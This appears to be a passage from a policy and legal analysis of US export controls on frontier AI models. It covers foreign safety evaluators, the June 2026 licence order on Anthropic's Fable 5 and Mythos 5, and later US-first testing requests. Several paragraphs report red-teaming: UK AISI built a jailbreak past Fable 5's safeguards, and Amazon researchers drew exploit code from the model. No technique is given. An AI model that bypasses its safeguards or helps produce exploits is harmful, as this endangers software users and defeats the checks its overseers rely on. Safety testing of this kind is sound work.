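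Suppose a UK AISI tester in London types prompts into a model on a server in Virginia and reads the replies. Under the advisory opinions, the developer has not exported software, and the tester's government job doesn't change that. But the Commerce Department took the opposite view of model access in June 2026, so a cautious developer can no longer treat the question as settled.

The answer also depends on what else the tester receives. A developer often explains how to use a special version of a model, and these instructions may count as technology if they are unpublished. If the tester can inspect source code or internal technical documents, the developer may also be releasing that material, in addition to providing a remote service. Turning off the safeguards makes the model's answers more likely to contain controlled information, for example about producing a pathogen, but does not by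 itself export the software.

BIS gives a software licence key the same classification as the software it unlocks, and one could argue that a login to a hosted model is such a key. However, a licence key normally lets users run software they already have, while a login gives them access to a service on someone else's machine. BIS does not appear to have ruled on whether a login counts as a key. The question matters much less if the model is EAR99, because the key would then be EAR99 too.

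A Canadian who works on an American team in Maryland and has no US permanent residency is a foreign person, however long they have worked there. Under settled rules, showing them technology or source code that is subject to the EAR is a deemed export to Canada. It requires a licence only if sending the same technology to Canada would. If the Canadian becomes a US permanent resident, the deemed-export rule no longer applies to them.

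The rule is harder to apply if the Canadian works with the weights themselves. It covers technology and source code but not object code. Weights resemble object code in that a computer uses them to run the model and a person can learn little by reading them. BIS classified them as technology in 2025, but that entry is no longer in force. The distinction may not matter for now, because a Canadian would probably not need a licence for EAR99 technology anyway. It would matter a great deal if BIS controlled weights again without an exception for employees.

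Deemed exports could occur even if an international evaluator sent its staff to a secure room at the developer's American office and the weights never left the country. The developer would have to consider each visitor's nationality separately, so a team with a Briton, a Kenyan and a Chinese citizen could involve three export destinations, wherever the evaluator is based. A briefing on how the developer built its safeguards is more likely to release technology than a session watching the model answer questions, which is unlikely to reveal its source code.

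If a licence is required, one licence might cover several people. BIS confirmed in an advisory opinion that a licence to send technology to a foreign company also covered certain of that company's permanent and regular foreign employees on temporary assignment in the United States, so they needed no further deemed-export licence. An international evaluator with permanent staff could try to do the same. This would be harder for an evaluator that borrows experts from member governments for a few weeks, because those experts might not count as its regular employees.

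**Sending a report with technical detail.** A bare score is not technology under the EAR, because it does not enable anyone to develop, produce or use the model. The same is generally true of a margin of error or a judgement that a safeguard is weak, so an institute can be fairly confident that the regulations do not cover such passages. Transcripts need more care because the control list already has entries for some cyber-intrusion tools and for technology used to make certain pathogens and toxins. A transcript containing either could require a licence even though the model needs none. Detailed accounts of the model's design may also be technology, although they would probably be EAR99.

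Information that is safe to publish can be exempted from export controls by publishing it. The exemption also covers drafts that an author intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers. CAISI could therefore write a paper with a foreign institute and exchange drafts before release, but it could not claim the exemption for material it intended to keep confidential.

Fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, has a separate exemption. The exemption still applies if a sponsor reviews the paper only to check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. The 30-day review in NIST's template would qualify if it were limited to that purpose. But if the institute accepts a broader restriction on publication for proprietary reasons, such as a strict confidentiality clause, the technology in its results can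 become subject to the EAR until the restriction ends. The exemption also covers only the results of the research, not controlled technology that a developer supplies for it.

Testing methods may also be exempt from the EAR if people release them while developing a standard that they intend to publish. "Standard" here includes procedures for assessing conformity, and the exemption covers EAR99 technology and a few other classes. The international network could therefore discuss many details of a common test, but using a model's weights to try out the test would not by itself exempt the weights.

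**Passing material to a third state.** It is settled US law that the EAR still apply to a US-origin item after it leaves the country, regardless of the British government's view. If UK AISI sends US-origin weights to Singapore, that is a reexport and must comply with the EAR, even though no American takes part. UK AISI's own report is different, because British officials wrote it and its findings may not be technology. If the report does contain technology drawn from controlled US technology, it can still fall outside the EAR when the US share is small. For most destinations the limit is 25% of the value, but UK AISI would have to file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this rule, and it is unclear how to value a paragraph about a safety filter.

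A body with an office in London and staff from many countries also has to consider deemed reexports within its own building, though the EAR exempt several common cases. If the body may lawfully receive the technology, it can release it to an employee whose country could also have received it from the United States without a specific licence. The conditions are light for permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of close US partners. For other permanent employees, the body must have procedures to prevent diversion and meet one of several further conditions, such as the employee holding a security clearance from the host government, or the body screening staff for contacts with arms-embargoed countries and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. Relying on these exemptions is more workable for an international evaluator than asking BIS about every recruit.

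### Sharing from Britain, the EU or China

An institute that complies with American law must still comply with its own country's law. A British institute that passes on an American model, for example, may have to satisfy both American and British law.

EU Regulation 2021/821 defines an export to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, and also making it available in electronic form to people there. Britain kept an earlier version of this regulation when it left the EU, and applies it alongside its Export Control Order 2008. An institute that puts controlled weights on a shared drive may therefore have exported them as soon as a colleague abroad can open the file. It is less clear that a login to a hosted model makes the software "available", since the user can operate the model but cannot obtain it.

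At the end of 2025, neither the British nor the EU control list had an entry specifically for AI model weights. Authorities can still require a licence for unlisted items, chiefly when they might be used in weapons of mass destruction or for military purposes in an embargoed country. Neither system has a general equivalent of the American deemed export, so UK AISI could normally brief a foreign visitor in London without a British export licence, although the visitor might need one to take controlled files home. Most dual-use items move freely between EU member states, so export law would rarely stop a German developer from sharing a model with a French institute.

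China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American approach. It applies when controlled items leave the country and when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreign ones. A Chinese institute could therefore need permission to give controlled technology to an international evaluator's team visiting Shanghai. The law covers services as well as goods and technologies, so if officials list a service, they have a clearer basis for regulating its remote use than the EAR provides. China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Since 2020 the restricted technologies have included some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation and interactive AI interfaces. Whether an entry covers a particular frontier model depends on the entry's wording and how the Chinese authorities interpret it.

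## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, using its power to apply such requirements to a single company. For the next two weeks no foreign national, including government testers in London, could lawfully use the company's two newest models without a licence.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic first showed a model called Mythos in April 2026. It was so effective at finding software security flaws that the company offered it only to vetted organisations, in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, according to Techzine. At first Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public version. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

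That public version was Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June with Claude Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that block requests resembling cyberattacks. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

The American and British governments had both tested the models in advance. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the US government and received its approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

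On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team (the staff who test a model's safeguards by attacking them), described on X a weakness the institute had found. Within a few hours of getting access, he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak, a way of bypassing the safeguards, that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it sometimes also succeeded on tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes the institute as calling this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

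Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. This does not contradict Davies, who reported only progress towards one. But a small team had made that progress in about three days, against safeguards that Anthropic considered far more effective than those of any earlier model.

The order seems to have had a different trigger. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

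Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

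Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence to serve a particular customer in London, so the licence requirement was not quite a ban. But the company had no licences that evening and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that, according to Dawn, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not address Fable 5, the public version, so Fable 5 stayed unavailable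 to everyone for a few days while some users had access to the more dangerous Mythos 5.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Accounts differ on why the government reversed the order. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to added safeguards, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes it to security commitments. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to either the safeguards or the commitments.

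Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. It also made commitments to the US government:

- expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks
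- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a common standard for the industry

By Anthropic's account, some of this was work it already did.

The new classifier fixed the flaw that officials had raised, which could explain why Fable 5 came back but not why Mythos 5 did, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards from the start. With Mythos 5, the government seems to have cared more about who the users were. The second letter limited them to approved partners, and even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. The actual conditions are not public, but most likely the fix secured Fable 5's return, officials gave up the formal order on Mythos 5 because they kept a say over who received it, and the broader commitments helped with both. S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal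 partial, which fits what happened to Mythos 5 in practice, even though its licence requirement had ended.

### The two legal grounds

The government did not publish either letter, so information about their legal basis comes from people who have seen or analysed them. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter of 12 June.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises the Commerce Department to establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

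The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS inform a person that specific exports, reexports or transfers of any item subject to the EAR require a licence. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters often came before broader public restrictions. The June order differed in the item it covered and the number of people it affected.

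### The government's argument

The department has never made its full reasoning public. The order is lawful only if the models are items export law can control, giving someone access to them counts as a release, there was an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the law allows a worldwide requirement.

The claim about the item is the easiest to defend, because Fable 5's weights are unpublished and American, and section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list. Mayer Brown objects that the letter controls the models themselves, whereas the only earlier control covered weights. The letter also does not identify what the two models are necessary for, which the statute's definition of technology requires. The government could answer that a model consists of weights and software, so an order on the model is an order on those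 parts.

That answer is good, but it makes the claim about access harder to defend, because a subscriber never receives the weights or the software. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a program sees neither the model's code nor its design, so it is hard to call this a release. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services support that view. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an expansion of export law to the "mere usage" of a model.

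The government's best reply is that a working exploit, or the technical knowledge behind it, might be controlled in its own right, and that the model's answers would send it abroad. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS meant to deal with offensive outputs and was not asserting jurisdiction over AI models generally. But this would justify requiring a licence for only some answers, and the order applied to every use, including a Canadian accountant's questions about a spreadsheet. The government has a stronger case for any foreign engineers at Anthropic who work with source code, since showing them controlled source code was already a deemed export.

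Anthropic's own statements support the government's case on the risk of diversion. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It had also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites this case. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record.

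The evidence that prompted the order is a weak argument for it if Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, because Chinese intelligence officers could then get what the Amazon researchers obtained without using Fable 5. Officials could reply that they were worried about what else the safeguards were blocking, and that a minor bypass suggested a major one was possible. UK AISI's finding gives this reply some support, although there is no public evidence that officials relied on that finding.

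They also had to explain why they had reportedly approved the release a few days earlier. At a House hearing in July, BIS Under Secretary Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belongs elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI was mainly worried about Mythos 5, or if it revised its view during June, but neither explanation is on record.

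The order's worldwide scope is harder to justify than its concern about risk. Section 744.22 is tied to specific countries, and Britain and Canada are not among them. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. In the government's favour, restricted technology is often diverted through third countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a stolen British login, and Anthropic could not verify who was typing. This is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous subscribers, but a poor one for restricting UK AISI, which CAISI had worked with for years.

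Section 4817(b)(1) might support a broader requirement, because it concerns the technology and not a list of military-intelligence destinations, but it may also require more procedure. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they say section 4817(b)(2) requires before it treated the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that no interagency review was required, because is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be correct for a letter under section 744.22(b), but it does not settle whether Commerce could skip the process attached to section 4817.

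The department thus seems to have relied on one provision to act quickly and on the other to give the order its broad scope. Neither provision alone would likely have supported the whole order, and the claims about access and worldwide scope would have been the hardest to defend in court. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly process for the future, in which BIS identifies the technical parameters that concern it and publishes a temporary control list entry that applies to every developer.

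### Congress and the court case

Two Democratic members of Congress, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked about the legal process and requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of any outside evaluators who took part. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who in the administration could restore access. They requested a response by 26 June.

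Kessler addressed only some of this in testimony the following month. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

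Some observers suspected that the order stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The suspicion was reasonable, given the timing and the lack of a published explanation. But the dispute is not needed to explain the order, because Anthropic had just released the model in question and the department settled with it in under three weeks.

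According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now know that BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they depart from the approach in the president's executive order of 2 June. That order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A developer deciding whether to let a foreign institute test a model first would have to consider Kessler's remark, whether or not a court would accept the legal theory behind it.

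No court has ruled on the theory. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

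Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open. A short order is hard to challenge because the customer's injury may end before a judge rules on the merits. Anthropic itself complied with the order, objected publicly and negotiated.

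### What the order meant for foreign evaluators

UK AISI almost certainly lost access on 12 June. None of the published accounts of the letter mentions an exception for allied governments or safety testing, and Anthropic announced it was removing access for all users. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Stack that while the ban lasted, UK AISI could not help Anthropic fix the vulnerabilities that worried the US government.

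The British government has not confirmed this directly. In the Lords debate on 16 June, the minister told peers that both models were unavailable worldwide and that the government was in touch with Washington. The minister spoke of UK AISI's testing in the past tense and did not say whether the institute could still use either model. Anthropic may have applied for a licence for UK AISI, or officials may have given some private assurance, but no account of either has become public.

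*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street officials lobbied across the US administration for an exemption. On 17 June, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported Washington's answer that there was "zero chance". The request seems to have been for British users in general. It is unknown whether anyone made a separate, narrower request for the institute, which would have been much easier to grant.

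The exemption of 26 June does not appear to have helped any foreign government. Anthropic described the organisations it covered as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) likewise refers to trusted US firms. There is no public list of the partners, so they could include a foreign body, but all the available descriptions suggest otherwise. The terms also had the odd result that a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a British official whose job was to test it for dangers could not.

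CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's new safeguards, and Anthropic reported their view when it announced the relaunch. The announcement does not mention UK AISI, although Anthropic had named the institute on 12 June as a tester of the original safeguards. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in force until 30 June, so UK AISI would have needed a licence to try the new classifier before then. UK AISI, which had just reported serious weaknesses in the safeguards, was therefore probably not involved when Anthropic and the US government strengthened them. RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find jailbreaks.

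The order would also have restricted sharing by anyone who already had a copy of a model. It covered reexports and in-country transfers, so an institute in London with Mythos 5's weights would have needed US permission to pass them even to another British body, though nothing suggests that UK AISI had the weights. The licence requirement applied to the models, not to what testers had already learned about them. Under the order, UK AISI could still have given its earlier results to another country's institute throughout June, subject to its agreement with Anthropic and the ordinary rules on technical content.

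From 1 July, UK AISI could use Fable 5 on the same terms as any customer. It is not publicly known whether or when Anthropic restored the deeper access that testers had before the launch, or when the institute could use Mythos 5 again. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, later received Mythos 5, so foreign government bodies were not permanently excluded from it. In September, more than two months after the June order ended, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to UK AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

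## Requests to withhold models from the UK institute until US tests are done

By September 2026, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to show its newest models to foreign testers. It still withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, apparently because the White House wanted US agencies to test new models first. US-first review is the practice of having US agencies test a model before any foreign government receives it. Developers can follow it voluntarily, without a contract clause or licence requiring them to.

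### The executive order of 2 June

US-first review has some support in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the licence order on Anthropic's models. The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

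Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. These partners may get the model before the public does. If they received it two weeks before launch, for example, the government could have had it for about six weeks by launch day. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14.

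The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure for the government's access, but leaves the details to the framework. These terms protect the developer, but they would probably also stop a US agency from sharing what it learned with a foreign institute. Officials may share their benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments or foreign evaluators. A foreign institute that waits for the US tests to finish therefore has no guarantee of seeing the results.

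It is unclear whether UK AISI could be one of the "trusted partners". If it could, the US government could already receive models up to 30 days before it under the order. But the order gives partners the role of promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which fits a bank or a power company better than a foreign testing institute. If UK AISI is not a partner, the order does not cover when it may receive a model.

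On either reading, the order does not forbid developers from sharing models with Britain. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. However, another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department relied on such powers when it sent Anthropic the licence order.

The framework was due by 1 August, but its terms are not public. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern in September about this lack of transparency. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The framework may have a clause on foreign testers that only the government and the developers know about.

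The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and several AI companies signed on 29 September, does not appear to address testing by foreign governments. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. According to Reuters, six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments concern the companies' own controls.

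### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. As with the previous pair, Mythos has looser safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released.

UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. From launch day, UK AISI could use Fable 5.1, but only as a customer and with the safeguards on.

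Anthropic let the American evaluation group METR test the new model, and METR reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's own about the risk from automated AI research. According to ITPro, the Financial Times reported that similar US organisations had access when UK AISI did not. So the model was ready for outside testing, and Anthropic had time to arrange some.

OpenAI did let UK AISI test its new flagship model that week. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and its monitorability (how well overseers can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's reasoning). A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The spokesperson also stressed that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and that the UK would keep testing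 the most advanced models.

British officials seem to have been more worried in private. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Financial Times' sources described concern in Whitehall and inside the institute. Officials spoke of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, and Ruberry reported fears that only Washington would be able to review frontier models. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out.

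A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The June order gives this office a consulting role in the framework but does not put it in charge.

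An unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), repeated the first reason.

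A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. But the only source for the stated motive is one anonymous official. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither heard back from the White House.

It is also unconfirmed that the request caused Anthropic's decision. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. The date of the request is not public, and the request can explain the decision only if officials made it by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Taken literally, this account would require the order to have arrived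 on the day of the release. Other accounts also do not support a word as strong as "ordered".

The best evidence of a link is Anthropic's launch announcement, which Stan quotes. It described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the US government to add more domestic and international partners. US officials therefore had a say in which foreign partners Anthropic added. Anthropic probably held the model back because officials wanted it to, even if the request that Politico described came later.

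The request may have affected other models too. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies these as the models the White House wanted withheld and counts this as UK AISI's second exclusion in one month. But all three were already on sale when Politico published its story, which, according to Stan, refers to new models in general. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested any of the three before launch.

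### Was this the policy for every new model?

The official's remark about "every new frontier model" could mean that US agencies always expect to test a model first, which is plausible, at least since the June order. It could also mean that the White House has always asked developers to withhold models from foreign governments until US tests are done, which is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier work.

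In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which would have been awkward if one institute had to wait for the other to finish. According to ITPro, UK AISI had access to the first Mythos model in April 2026. It also had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and then tested GPT-6 Astra.

None of these cases disproves the official's claim, because UK AISI could have tested the models after the US agencies finished and before the launch. The US government also tested Fable 5 before its release, for example, but no published dates show which country's testers started or finished first. If US agencies did go first each time, they left UK AISI some time before release. They left none with Mythos 5.1, so by September the policy itself, how firmly officials applied it, or how long the US tests took had changed.

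GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to reconcile with the official's account. It was OpenAI's most powerful model and came out within days of Mythos 5.1, yet UK AISI tested it and not Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have given US agencies its model earlier, so that they finished in time for UK AISI to test it too. It is also possible that the White House had not yet asked OpenAI to wait, or that OpenAI did not comply. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

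The official's security reason has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, and a government would want its own defenders among them. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on the same day as Mythos 5.1, and says in the system card that Fable 5.1 lets users at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities. From 1 September, then, ordinary customers abroad could use it to look for flaws. Fable 5.1 still blocked riskier requests, so there was some reason to withhold Mythos 5.1, but it is harder to see why government testers in an allied country could not have it.

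Britain also has systems to protect. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that two pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. If early access helps defenders, delaying Britain's access has a drawback that the official's explanation leaves out.

The reason "because they're American companies" does not depend on how dangerous a model is. It would justify making every foreign evaluator wait for US agencies to finish testing any American model, even a harmless one. It fits Google DeepMind less well, because that developer is American-owned but headquartered in London and has promised UK AISI priority technical access. It is unclear whether Google received the request. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Telegraph's later account of the reversal,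 which Butcher relays, also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models UK AISI could test again.

### Why a developer might comply

No public rule stopped Anthropic from giving UK AISI a login to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. But after the June licence order and Kessler's remark to Congress about it, a developer could reasonably expect that refusing a request to withhold a model would lead to a licence requirement.

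Developers also need the government's cooperation because, under the framework, officials help choose the trusted partners who get a model early. Anthropic was working with the US government to add more partners for Mythos 5.1, many of them presumably paying customers. If Anthropic had annoyed the officials, those customers might have had to wait longer for access.

Britain had much less leverage. Companies give UK AISI access voluntarily, so Anthropic faced no penalty for excluding it. Anthropic did lose useful testing, as the institute's work on Fable 5 had shown, but it could get at least some outside testing from American groups such as METR.

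Anthropic may also have agreed with the White House. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and US-first review applies the same reasoning to governments, although it makes a friendly testing institute wait.

Of these reasons, the memory of the June order probably mattered most to Anthropic. It explains OpenAI's position less well, because the order did not target OpenAI and OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra. In October, a Reuters story in The Straits Times reported that developers could again share models with Britain "without running afoul of" the Trump administration. That wording suggests that developers had worried more about displeasing the administration than about breaking a law.

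An informal request is also harder for an evaluator to contest than a formal order. The June order left room for a licence application or a lawsuit. A private request has no application process, and if the developer accepts it, outsiders may not learn that officials made it. The executive order does not help evaluators, because it expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. A foreign institute can still lobby or ask the developer to refuse the request.

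### The reversal and UK access since October

Britain's lobbying seems to have worked. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The next day the British government said UK AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Narayan told Bloomberg that the UK had worked closely with the US to keep that access, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

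These explanations come from the British side. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it is not publicly known why the White House changed its mind. The Straits Times describes the reversal as part of a broader softening by the administration, whose new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. The timing is consistent with a link, but the story gives no evidence that one decision led to the other.

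Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If it began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, it lasted 40 days.

Neither government has published any conditions for the restored access. US agencies might still test first and leave UK AISI some time before launch, or both countries might now test at the same time. It is also unclear whether the arrangement covers versions with reduced safeguards. Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

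The first big releases after the reversal came in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Two weeks later, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute had tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both solved it. It ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI must have given it more access than ordinary customers get.

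The paper's summary does not give the dates of the tests. UK AISI may well have had GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, because OpenAI was giving other outsiders early access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got the model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. But UK AISI could also have done its cyber tests in the two weeks after release, so its publication does not prove that it had access before launch.

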